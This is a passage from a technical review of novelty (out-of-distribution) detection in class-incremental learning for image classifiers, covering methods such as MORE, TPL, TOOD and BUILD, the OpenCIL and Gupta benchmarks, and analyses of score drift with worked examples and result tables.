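The results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. AUROC and accuracy moved in opposite directions for four of the 13 methods. For one of these, a replay method called HAL, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 while accuracy rose from 33% to 45%. A higher average AUROC therefore doesn't always mean higher accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern cross-entropy losses and not AUROC.

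### Using replayed samples to train the detectors

HAT+CSI trains each detector without data from other tasks, whereas MORE, also by Kim and colleagues, uses images of earlier tasks from the replay buffer as examples of inputs to reject. Each task's output layer learns to assign these images to an extra "OOD" class. MORE adds small trainable modules to a frozen pretrained transformer and protects them with HAT's masks.

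In the running example, the first task has no earlier images to learn from, while the fifth has images from eight earlier classes. MORE corrects this imbalance by retraining the old output layers with samples from later tasks. It also multiplies each class probability by a factor that is higher when the image's features lie close to one of the task's class means. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy averaged over the stages was 76.9% without these additions, about 3.4 points higher with either one alone, and 81.2% with both.

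MORE needs few stored images. Halving the buffer lowered its final accuracy, averaged over five test sequences, from 71.6% to 71.4%, while DER++'s fell from 66.9% to 62.2%. A few examples may be enough to teach a detector what to reject, whereas DER++ relies on the stored images to retain what it learned about the old classes.

Kim and colleagues also tested open-world detection by treating the classes of future tasks as unknown. AUROC, averaged over all stages except the last, was 0.822 for MORE and 0.781 for DER++. The comparison somewhat favours MORE because MORE used its own distance-based score, while the other methods used the largest softmax probability. A model can detect unknown inputs fairly well without classifying known ones accurately. MUC, which limits weight changes, had the second-highest AUROC, at 0.810, but an average accuracy of only 58.8%.

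ROW, the algorithm in the learnability paper, separates detection from within-task prediction further by giving each task two output layers, one for each job. Kim and colleagues report an average accuracy of 73.7%, two points above MORE. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, removing the within-task layer lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 72.3%, and removing the distance factor as well lowered it to 67.5%.

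### Comparing a task with its alternatives

An ordinary OOD detector estimates how typical an input is of one task. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that this wastes information when the alternatives are other learned tasks, because the replay buffer contains examples of them. Their method, TPL, scores each task by the likelihood ratio

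$$\frac{p_k(x)}{p_{\text{other}}(x)}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability density of inputs from task $k$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the density of inputs from all other learned tasks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test at the same false-alarm rate separates the two groups better. The ratio also maximises AUROC.

Suppose one feature is normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in task 1 and 0.1 in the other tasks. An ordinary detector gives a value of 0 a higher score than a value of 1 because 0 is more typical of task 1. But 0 is ten times as likely to occur in the other tasks as in task 1. A value of 1 is much stronger evidence for task 1 because it is almost impossible in the other tasks.

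TPL approximates the ratio in feature space. It combines the image's closeness to the task's class means with its distance from the nearest stored images of other tasks. It then adds information from the task's largest logit and converts the combined scores into task probabilities with a softmax. Like MORE and ROW, it uses HAT to protect earlier tasks. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. All results use the same transformer, which was pretrained without the ImageNet classes similar to those in the tests.

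| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | Average of five test sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 84.6 | 69.7 | 54.2 | 66.9 |
| MORE | 89.2 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| ROW | 91.0 | 74.7 | 63.2 | 73.7 |
| TPL | 92.3 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 76.2 |
| Joint training | 95.8 | 82.8 | 72.5 | 81.3 |

Adding only the likelihood ratio to HAT raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 71.3%. Adding only the largest logit raised it to 68.7%, and adding both raised it to 76.2%. Lin and colleagues also applied 20 OOD detection methods to class-incremental learning and found a linear relationship between AUROC and accuracy, which supports the link more broadly than the ODIN test does.

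In their experiments, TPL's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet in ten tasks rose from 67.2% to 83.9% when the transformer was pretrained on all of ImageNet, including the overlapping classes. The full dataset also contains more images, so overlap may not explain the entire difference. Without pretraining, TPL averaged 57.5%, compared with 54.2% for the next-best method. Momeni and colleagues have since reported matching joint training with AnaCP.

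TPL's gains are evidence only for closed-world detection, where every input belongs to a learned task. Its ratio compares each task with the other learned tasks, so it doesn't account for unknown classes. For example, a photograph of a truck may be far from both task 1 and the stored images of other tasks. Its distance from the stored images raises its score for task 1, even though the truck belongs to neither group.

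### Separate normalisation for each task

Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of weights that each task needs. They freeze the convolutional layers of a pretrained network and train separate batch normalisation layers and an output layer for each task. Batch normalisation rescales a feature $z$ as

$$q = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trainable. If a feature has a value of 6, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, its standardised value is 1. A task with $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 0$ amplifies it to 3, while a task with $\gamma = 0.1$ reduces it to 0.1. Each task can therefore emphasise different features without changing the shared filters.

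The method trains about 15,000 parameters per task, while Zhou and colleagues estimate that MORE trains about 24 million. After each task, the method retrains every output layer on a class-balanced sample from the replay buffer. This teaches the older layers to assign later classes to their "unknown" class and makes the outputs of different tasks more comparable. Zhou and colleagues report that the method had the best class-incremental accuracy of those they compared on two medical and two natural-image datasets.

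Picking the lowest "unknown" probability always selects a task, even for a foreign unknown that every output layer rejects. If five layers give an image of a house number "unknown" probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99, the system assigns it to task 4. To reject the image, the system would also need a threshold on the lowest probability, and that threshold would have to remain suitable as the number of tasks grows.

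## Why novelty scores drift as classes are added

A threshold remains suitable only if samples of an old class keep scoring about as high as they did when the trainer chose it, but their scores usually fall. After task 5, a cat photograph may score as less familiar than a house number from another dataset, even though the network still labels it "cat". A 2026 paper introducing TOOD (task-aware OOD score calibration), a correction for these scores, measured the drop across several class-incremental methods and proposed two causes, one in the output layer and one in the features.

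### OOD forgetting and accuracy forgetting

Let $A_{i,j}$ be the AUROC for separating task $j$'s test samples from a fixed pool of unknown samples after training on task $i$. After the last task $T$, OOD forgetting for task $j$ is

$$\text{OODF}_j = A_{j,j} - A_{T,j}$$

If AUROC for cats and dogs is 90% after task 1 and 62% after task 5, OOD forgetting is 28 points. Accuracy forgetting is the same difference, calculated with accuracy instead of AUROC.

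Accuracy and AUROC can diverge because accuracy depends on how the logits of different classes rank within one photograph, while AUROC depends on how scores rank across photographs. Lowering every logit by 10 on every cat photograph doesn't change any predictions, but it lowers their scores relative to those of the unknown samples.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compares several output layers attached to the same frozen, pretrained transformer. The system learned the CUB bird species in 20 tasks, with species from the next task used as unknowns. A linear output layer had a final accuracy of 61.7% and an AUROC of 79.6%. Nearest-mean classification had a higher accuracy, 81.4%, but a lower AUROC, 76.3%. This result may partly reflect the default familiarity score, the largest softmax probability, which may suit distances to class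 means poorly.

### The confidence gap

TOOD's developers trained iCaRL on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, starting with aeroplanes and cars. The energy score of the first task's test images fell from about 18 after that task to about 6 by the end of the sequence, when unknown images scored between 6 and 8. AUROC for the first task dropped by 35 points, although accuracy stayed high.

The difference in scale between old and new logits is called the confidence gap. The old logits shrink because softmax training lowers the logits of classes missing from the current training data, but their ranking stays the same. For example, an aeroplane photograph with logits of 18 for "aeroplane" and 9 for "car" has an energy score of 18.0. If those logits later fall to 6 and 2, and the eight newer classes have logits of 1, the network still predicts "aeroplane", but the energy score drops to 6.1.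 An image of a house number with a single logit of 7 then scores higher than the aeroplane and so appears more familiar.

During the run, the scores of known images moved towards those of unknown images, which stayed roughly constant. *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark, describes the resulting errors, with detectors rejecting more old-class samples and mistaking more unknown samples for new classes as tasks accumulate.

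iCaRL is a favourable case for showing that accuracy can survive a fall in energy, because its nearest-mean predictions don't use the logits.

Adding classes can also narrow the gap without shrinking any old logit, because the energy score sums over every class. An unknown image with a logit of 4 for each class has an energy score of 4 + log 2 = 4.7 with two classes and 4 + log 10 = 6.3 with ten, while a known image with one logit of 18 stays at 18.0. In the iCaRL run, this effect must have been small or offset by falling logits, since the unknown images' scores barely changed.

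Udayangani and colleagues found that detection also worsens with a task's age when the pretrained network is frozen. They trained on ImageNet-R in five tasks, then counted one learned task at a time as known. False-positive rates were considerably higher for older tasks than for recent ones. The frozen weights can't have caused this, so the cause is probably in the parts that still train, which are the output layer and a small set of added parameters called prompts. However, they compared tasks of different ages at one moment, so the results don't show how much detection worsened for any one task. The unknowns were also future classes, not foreign ones.

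### Manifold crowding

Some detectors avoid logits and measure how far an image's features lie from those of known classes. These detectors can get worse even if the old features don't move, because each new task occupies part of the feature space, including regions that used to separate known from unknown samples. The TOOD paper calls this manifold crowding.

Suppose a house number's nearest neighbours in the five tasks lie at distances of 2.2, 2.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 1.6. Its distance to the nearest known sample is 2.2 after tasks 1 and 2, 1.9 after tasks 3 and 4, and 1.6 after task 5. The house number looks more familiar even though no old sample has moved.

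With iCaRL on CIFAR-10 and real house numbers as unknowns, the median distance from an unknown sample to its nearest known sample fell 28%, from 2.20 after the first task to 1.59 after the fifth. Two other effects could have contributed. Searching a larger pool finds closer neighbours even when the extra samples come from the same classes. If all the features shrank by 28%, every distance would also fall by 28% without making detection harder. Using pools of equal size and dividing each distance by the typical distance between known samples would remove both effects.

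Crowding doesn't require training in sequence. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, analysed a model with no training at all. Each of $k$ known classes is a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds are centred at distance $r$ from the origin, in perpendicular directions. The unknown samples form a cloud around the origin. A sample's familiarity is the sum of $\exp(-\tfrac12 d^2)$ over the classes, where $d$ is its distance to the class centre. The average familiarity of known samples exceeds that of unknown samples by

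$$D = A_0 - A_r + (k-1)\,(A_{\sqrt2\,r} - A_r)$$

where $A_\gamma$ is the average contribution from a class whose centre is $\gamma$ away from the sample's own cloud centre. Centres of different classes are $\sqrt2\,r$ apart, but each is only $r$ from the unknown cloud. Every extra class therefore adds more familiarity to unknown samples than to samples of the other known classes, so $D$ falls as $k$ grows.

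For clouds with a variance of 1 in every direction, $A_\gamma$ is proportional to $e^{-\gamma^2/4}$. With $A_0$ scaled to 1 and $r = 3$, $D$ falls from 0.80 for two classes to 0.05 for ten. With $r = 6$, $D$ is still 0.999 for ten classes. In this model, crowding is severe only when the classes lie close to the unknown samples.

Results that Morteza and Li compiled for jointly trained networks show a similar pattern. Averaged over the same six sets of unknown images, AUROC for the energy score was 91.9% when the known classes were the ten in CIFAR-10 and 79.6% when they were the hundred in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, part of OOD forgetting probably comes from the increase in the number of known classes and would also occur in a jointly trained control network.

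### A toy experiment that separates the two effects

In a real network, the output layer grows at the same time as new classes fill the feature space. To separate these effects, the TOOD paper uses an artificial problem much like Morteza and Li's model. It has 16 Gaussian classes centred on a sphere in 16 dimensions, with the unknown samples in the middle. A small network learns the classes two at a time over eight tasks.

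In the first version, the classes are well separated and the data never change, but the newest task's scores still drifted about 18 energy units above those of the first task. Correcting this drift with TOOD recovered up to 5.1 points of AUROC over the first five tasks. In the second version, the output layer has a fixed size but the classes overlap. AUROC fell to about 50%, and the correction recovered essentially none of the loss.

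The experiment shows that a confidence gap can arise without any change in the data's geometry. Its designers also attribute the gap to score drift with no change in representation, but hidden features can change as a network trains, even when its inputs are fixed. Adding classes to a linear layer on a frozen feature extractor would be a cleaner test. The overlap version is also extreme, because the samples are so mixed together that detection is at chance, and no adjustment to the scores could be expected to help. Both versions used a single random seed.

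### Correcting each task's energy separately

Applying the same increasing function $g$ to every score can't improve detection, because $g(S(x)) > g(S(x'))$ exactly when $S(x) > S(x')$. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so adding 12 to every energy score or tripling every score doesn't change AUROC. FPR@95 also stays the same, because the threshold moves with the scores.

TOOD instead computes a separate energy score for each task from only that task's classes $C_t$:

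$$E_t(x) = \log \sum_{c \in C_t} \exp z_c(x)$$

It then uses a small calibration set from each task, usually the replay buffer, to find the task's mean energy $\mu_t$ on its own samples. The simpler of its two versions shifts every task to the level of the newest one and keeps the highest result:

$$S(x) = \max_t\,\bigl(E_t(x) + \mu_T - \mu_t\bigr)$$

The system doesn't need to know which task a test image belongs to, only which classes each task introduced.

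In the example below, the mean energy is 6 for task 1 (cats and dogs) and 16 for task 2 (cows and horses), so the correction adds 10 to every task 1 energy.

| Photograph | Task 1 energy | Task 2 energy | Ordinary energy score | Task 1 energy + 10 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (known) | 6.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Cow (known) | 1.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| House number (unknown) | 1.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
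| Fox (unknown) | 6.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The ordinary score ranks the house number above the cat. The correction reverses this order because the cat's score comes from task 1 and rises by the full 10 points, while the house number's score rises by only 3.5. On the first three photographs, AUROC improves from 50% to 100%.

The fox resembles a dog, so the correction boosts its score as much as the cat's, and it then scores above the cow. With all four photographs, AUROC is 75% both before and after the correction. TOOD therefore depends on unknown samples not resembling any old task too closely.

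The second version uses medians instead of means and equalises the spread of each task's scores, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Both versions add half the difference between the two highest corrected task energies, on the assumption that a known image has a clearly higher energy in one task than in the others. This assumption fails for the fox, whose final score would be 22.8, compared with 18.5 for the cow.

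Shifting each task's energy to a common level matters more than treating the tasks separately. Dividing each task's energy by its own spread, without shifting it, lowered AUROC by an average of 3.6 points across five learning methods and two datasets, whereas TOOD raised it by 3.1. How the classes are grouped matters little, since splitting each task into smaller groups lowered AUROC by only 0.5 points.

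Udayangani and colleagues also found that old and new tasks need different treatment, but they changed the output layer instead of correcting its scores. They started with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which builds its outputs from adjustable curves made of many small bumps. Narrower bumps respond to a smaller range of feature values, which can help separate a known sample from a nearby unknown one. Their version, TA-KAN, uses the narrowest bumps for the oldest task. With five tasks and a minimum relative width of 0.5, the widths from oldest task to newest are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.

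On CUB, averaged over three task lengths, the ordinary KAN had an FPR@95 of 63.5% and an accuracy of 78.4%. Narrowing every bump reduced these to 60.1% and 76.1%. TA-KAN lowered FPR@95 further, to 58.0%, and kept accuracy at 78.0%. At test time, TA-KAN chooses a width by inferring which task an image most resembles, so it uses the wrong width if it infers the wrong task.

### Gains and losses by learning method

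TOOD's correction was tested on five class-incremental methods. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with means and standard deviations over three runs. The unknown samples came from six other datasets, two similar to CIFAR-10 and four quite different. DER is a simpler form of the replay method DER++, and LwF is Learning without Forgetting.

| Method | Average accuracy | AUROC, largest softmax probability | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, TOOD (mean shift) | Gain over energy score |
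|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 72.7% | 69.0 ± 0.6 | 61.2 ± 0.7 | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 8.1 |
| BiC | 77.5% | 68.3 ± 0.6 | 67.2 ± 1.0 | 71.6 ± 0.2 | 4.4 |
| LwF | 67.9% | 66.3 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 0.5 | 73.2 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| iCaRL | 80.9% | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 65.9 ± 1.5 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 0.6 |
| WA | 80.2% | 74.2 ± 2.1 | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 78.3 ± 2.1 | 0.2 |

DER's large gain only brings it level with scoring by the largest softmax probability, which needs no correction when all the logits fall by the same amount. TOOD still has a lower FPR@95 than this score for DER (68.3% against 71.1%) and a higher AUROC for the other four methods.

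The gains for iCaRL and WA are much smaller than the variation between runs. But both scores come from the same trained networks, so comparing them run by run would be a more sensitive test. In a separate sweep, the bonus for standing out in one task added about 0.9 points for iCaRL, more than its total gain here. Shifting the tasks may therefore not have helped iCaRL, even though it showed the confidence gap most clearly.

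Samples in the replay buffer may score differently from test samples of the same old classes. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found that networks trained with small buffers cluster the stored samples unusually tightly and place the mean of a class's stored samples further out than the mean of all its samples. If stored aeroplanes have higher energies than new ones for this reason, TOOD will underestimate how far the task's scores have fallen and shift them too little. Calibrating with images held out from training would test this explanation. Fine-tuning with *OpenCIL*'s energy regularisation raised iCaRL's AUROC to 73.5% in a single run, which also suggests that iCaRL had room to improve.

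TOOD argues that the correction helps most when a method lets its logits drift, but the gains only partly fit this claim. BiC already corrects its new logits but gained 4.4 points, whereas LwF has no such correction and gained 1.0.

The results on ImageNet-1K, with 100 tasks of ten classes, are more mixed:

| Method | Average accuracy | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, TOOD (mean shift) | FPR@95, energy score | FPR@95, TOOD (mean shift) |
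|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 28.9% | 59.2% | 65.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| DER | 30.8% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| WA | 26.8% | 70.1% | 65.7% | 76.4% | 77.4% |

BiC's AUROC rose by 6.0 points, but WA's fell by 4.4. The developers describe WA's change as marginal, although it is as large as BiC's gain on CIFAR-10. These are single runs, so the size of either change is uncertain. With 100 tasks, an unknown image has 100 chances to receive a high corrected score, which may explain some of the loss.

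The correction's effect also depends on the type of network. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, it changed WA's AUROC from 71.9% to 71.7% with a small convolutional network. With a pretrained vision transformer, it raised WA's AUROC from 60.9% to 68.3% but left DER's almost unchanged. The WA and DER transformers both had about 86% accuracy on the newest task and at most 30% on older ones, so the difference in gains suggests that the correction's effect depends on something other than uneven accuracy. However, each transformer result comes from one run.

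TOOD can't undo crowding. When its developers applied the same kind of correction to distances from class prototypes, average AUROC fell by 0.76 points.

### Does feature drift cause OOD forgetting?

The TOOD study also compared learning methods by how much their features for old tasks had changed. Feature drift correlated strongly with accuracy loss (r = 0.88) but only weakly with OOD forgetting (r = 0.365, p = 0.27). The study concluded that accuracy loss and OOD forgetting have distinct mechanisms.

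The second correlation is too imprecise to support that conclusion alone. A correlation of 0.365 with a p-value of 0.27 implies a sample of about 11 methods. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly −0.30 to 0.79, which is compatible with no relationship or with a moderate or strong one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

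The relevant test is whether the two correlations differ. If the first also comes from 11 methods, its interval is about 0.59 to 0.97, which overlaps the other's. Treating the correlations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference. This is only a rough guide, because both correlations use the same methods and drift measurements and so aren't independent. Several of the methods also share components such as replay and distillation, which reduces the effective sample size.

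The measure of drift has a blind spot as well. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar images are to one another before and after training. In its linear form it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\;\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new features, with one row per image and the mean of each feature subtracted, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is unchanged. Multiplying all the new features by one third divides the numerator and denominator by 9, so CKA stays the same.

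Such a change would greatly affect the energy score. If the output layer has no bias terms and every feature of an aeroplane photograph shrinks to a third of its size, the photograph's logits shrink to a third too. A logit of 18 becomes 6, but the ranking of classes stays the same and CKA shows no drift. The iCaRL run showed this pattern, so a high CKA can't establish that the output layer alone was responsible. Measuring the average length of the feature vectors at each stage would distinguish between the two explanations.

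Lanzillotta and colleagues give a reason to expect features to shrink when the network trains without replay. They tracked the mean features of each CIFAR-100 class along the directions that separate the classes currently in training. Soon after a new task began, the old classes' means had almost no component in those directions. The same was true of classes the network had never learned, so in this respect the forgotten samples had become out-of-distribution.

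They then proved what happens to such classes late in training, once the features of the current classes have settled into tight, evenly spaced clusters. Gradient updates no longer affect the old means, but weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, keeps reducing them. After $n$ further steps, the mean is

$$\mu(t_0 + n) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n\,\mu(t_0)$$

where $\mu(t_0)$ is the part left outside the active directions, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the mean shrinks to 61% of its length after 10,000 steps and to 8% after 50,000. The result assumes a sufficiently small learning rate and doesn't describe the early steps, when much of the forgetting may occur.

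In their experiments, small replay buffers kept old classes linearly separable in feature space, but the output layer needed far larger buffers to classify them well. This fits the confidence gap, in which the features remain useful but the scores become misleading. The role of feature drift may therefore depend on replay, and a correlation that pools methods with and without it could hide the relationship.

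Lanzillotta and colleagues measured whether a linear probe could tell old classes from one another, not whether it could tell them from unknown samples. Training a new probe at each stage to separate old-class features from those of foreign unknowns would show how much of the difference between the two remains in the features and how much of it the familiarity score does not capture.

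## What benchmarks show about novelty detection during class-incremental learning

When later training lowers a network's scores for old classes, a detector starts to reject samples from those classes as unknown. Two large benchmarks have measured how much detection suffers across many combinations of learners and detectors. They take their unknown samples from different sources, and their results appear to conflict on whether detection always gets worse when accuracy does.

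### Forgotten samples as a separate group

Before either benchmark, Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, asked how a detector treats known samples that the network has forgotten. After each task, they sorted the test samples into three groups. "In" holds samples from learned classes that the network classifies correctly, and "Out" holds samples from classes it has yet to learn. The forgotten samples form the third group:

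$$\text{Forg}_t = \{x \text{ from task } k < t : M_k(x) = y,\ M_t(x) \neq y\}$$

Here $M_k$ is the network just after task $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. A cat photo belongs to this group if the network labelled it "cat" after task 1 but labels it "cow" after task 2. If the network has never classified a cat photo correctly, the photo belongs to no group.

Aljundi and colleagues planned a separate detection test for each pair of groups. If forgotten samples score between the other two groups, a system could identify them and use them to relearn old classes.

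One test sequence split Tiny-ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes. With a shared output layer and 25 stored images per class, plain replay ended with an average accuracy of 26.2% and average forgetting of 24.7 points. The network had therefore forgotten roughly as many samples as it still classified correctly. With 50 images per class, accuracy rose to 32.1% and forgetting fell to 14.2 points.

The later benchmarks count every test sample from a learned class as known, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

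### Four learners and six outside datasets

*OpenCIL* combined 15 detectors with four learners: iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER, which adds parts to the network as it learns. Nine of the detectors compute a score from the trained network, while the other six train an extra output layer on its frozen features. Neither kind changes the learner's predictions, so each learner's accuracy is the same with every detector.

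The known classes came from CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images, or ImageNet-1K, with 20,000. The unknown samples for each came from six outside datasets, so they were all foreign unknowns. The benchmark shows AUROC after each step only as curves, but its tables give averages over sequences of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then AUROC averaged across the outside datasets and across the 15 detectors and the benchmark's own method. Both are in per cent.

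| Learner | CIFAR-100, 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | ImageNet-1K, 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 62.7 / 71.8 | 60.1 / 70.3 | 58.2 / 69.9 | 48.9 / 69.1 | 44.4 / 65.9 | 40.9 / 62.6 |
| BiC | 64.1 / 71.1 | 61.7 / 69.2 | 55.9 / 69.6 | 53.3 / 73.5 | 49.6 / 69.4 | 42.3 / 65.6 |
| WA | 68.1 / 74.9 | 65.9 / 72.9 | 61.4 / 71.2 | 58.4 / 70.0 | 52.2 / 67.0 | 46.0 / 62.7 |
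| FOSTER | 68.8 / 75.2 | 66.0 / 74.7 | 63.5 / 73.1 | 57.8 / 71.9 | 52.3 / 68.9 | 46.0 / 66.7 |

Two biases in the networks' confidence grew as the networks learned more classes. They were often less confident about samples from old classes than about unknown samples, and when they mistook an unknown sample for a known one, they were more confident if they assigned it to a new class than an old one.

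In the step-by-step curves, AUROC falls quickly at first and then levels off, while accuracy keeps falling. *OpenCIL* concludes that forgetting is less persistent in detection than in classification, but averaging over tasks could produce the same shape. If all tasks have equally many test samples, overall AUROC is the mean of the tasks' AUROCs. If each task's AUROC starts at 85%, drops to 65% when the next task arrives and then stays there, overall AUROC is 85% after one task, 75% after two, 69% after five and 67% after ten. The curve flattens because the newest task makes up a shrinking share of the average. Accuracy also has further to fall, since chance is 50% for AUROC but 1% for choosing among 100 classes.

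### Energy regularisation for old and new classes

To counter the two biases, *OpenCIL* introduces bi-directional energy regularisation (BER). At each step, BER freezes the learner and trains an extra output layer that serves only for detection. It adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss, each with a weight of 0.1:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \text{mean}\,\max(0,\, a - E(x))^2 + \text{mean}\,\max(0,\, E(\bar x) - b)^2$$

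$$L_{\text{old}} = \text{mean}\,\max(0,\, a - E(\bar m))^2$$

Here $E$ is the energy score, and $a$ is greater than $b$. The image $x$ comes from a new class. $\bar x$ blends two images from different new classes and stands in for an unknown sample, while $\bar m$ blends a stored old image with a new one and is treated as known. The signs in the paper's printed equations contradict one another, so these formulas follow its description instead.

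If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 4, a cow photograph with an energy of 12 adds nothing to the loss. A blend of a cow image and a horse image with an energy of 7 adds 9, so training pushes its energy down. A stored cat image with an energy of 6 adds 16, so training pushes its energy up. BER never uses blends of old images as unknown samples, because stored images tend to lie near the centre of their class and rejecting blends of them would shrink the region that the network assigns to old classes.

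Blending old images with new ones may contribute little. *OpenCIL* sets the new image's share of the blend to 0.002, which changes a pixel by at most half a brightness level out of 255. If the code uses this value directly, $\bar m$ is almost identical to the stored image, and any benefit comes from raising the energy of replayed samples.

The table gives AUROC in per cent for ten-step sequences.

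| Learner | CIFAR-100: energy score | Best other detector | BER | ImageNet-1K: energy score | Best other detector | BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| BiC | 69.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 71.9 |
| WA | 73.0 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| FOSTER | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 70.5 |

BER beats the plain energy score by up to 3.8 points, but it beats the best alternative by less than one point. Its lead also depends on the step size. In five-step sequences on CIFAR-100, ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, scored higher than BER for three of the four learners.

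For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the new-class term alone raised AUROC by 2.2 points and the old-class term alone by 1.6, and their effects were roughly additive. Most of the gain came from unknown samples that look very different from the known classes. AUROC rose from 56.2% to 62.6% on textures and from 86.6% to 91.6% on handwritten digits, but only from 70.7% to 71.6% on CIFAR-10.

### More than 450 combinations

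The December 2025 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues covers more methods but uses only CIFAR-100, split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. It pairs 15 learners with 14 detectors, which gives 210 combinations. Training six of the learners with each of three techniques meant to improve detection, then applying all 14 detectors, adds another 252.

After each task, the classes of all later tasks count as unknown. No unknown classes remain after the last task, so the average leaves out that stage, when the network has forgotten the most.

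The table gives average accuracy over ten tasks and AUROC for novelty detection using the largest softmax probability, both in per cent. DynamicER adds features and output units for each task. The joint network trains on all past and current data at every stage.

| Learner | Accuracy, 10 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network | 76.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
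| BiC | 62.0 | 68.0 | 64.7 | 62.7 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 | 67.7 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| ER-ACE (a replay method) | 57.2 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Plain replay | 54.4 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 45.6 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

The joint network, which serves as a control, has an AUROC near 74% regardless of the number of tasks, whereas every other learner gets worse as the same 100 classes arrive in smaller groups. Learning in sequence therefore harms detection, beyond the effect of having more known classes.

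The most reliable scores across learners were simple ones, namely the largest softmax probability, the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the predictions. The strongest pairings used the energy score or the largest logit with replay-based learners such as ER-ACE, DER, iCaRL and BiC.

Detectors based on stored feature statistics usually did worse. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, measures an input's distance from each class mean, scaled by how the features vary. The benchmark adds statistics for new classes without recomputing the old ones, so the old means become outdated as the features change. However, this detector scored 12 points higher with iCaRL than with the joint network. Gupta and colleagues suggest that iCaRL's use of class means for classification helps distance-based detectors.

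Two of the training techniques had very uneven effects. Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about 300,000 images from outside the known classes. With ten tasks, it raised AUROC for plain replay by 6.9 points and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. For BiC it raised AUROC by 7.4 points but lowered accuracy by 6.2, and for iCaRL it lowered AUROC by 7.6 points and accuracy by 32.8. LogitNorm, which limits the scale of the logits, lowered BiC's accuracy by 24.3 points. PixMix, which blends training images with pictures of fractals, improved AUROC for all six learners and reduced accuracy only for ER-ACE.

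### Detection without a replay buffer

Feature statistics can stay current if the learner protects old features from change. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this to remove the replay buffer from MORE, which trains each task's output layer to reject stored images from other tasks. Their version, BUILD, keeps MORE's frozen pretrained transformer and masked modules but trains each output layer only on its own task. At test time, BUILD computes a familiarity score from every output layer, picks the class with the highest score, and compares the scores with a threshold to reject unknown inputs.

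The table shows results for each method's better-performing type of score, which is softmax probability for MORE and energy for BUILD, both combined with Mahalanobis distance. MORE-FW is a version of MORE that keeps the buffer but does not retrain old output layers. All figures are percentages, and the unknown samples come from future classes.

| Test | Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting | AUROC |
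|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | MORE | 70.4 | 22.4 | 81.1 |
| | MORE-FW | 71.7 | 3.1 | 80.7 |
| | BUILD | 73.5 | 8.6 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | MORE | 69.9 | 22.3 | 80.0 |
| | MORE-FW | 70.2 | 4.5 | 78.2 |
| | BUILD | 69.0 | 10.4 | 78.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | MORE-FW | 61.9 | 5.0 | 81.3 |
| | BUILD | 64.6 | 9.2 | 85.8 |

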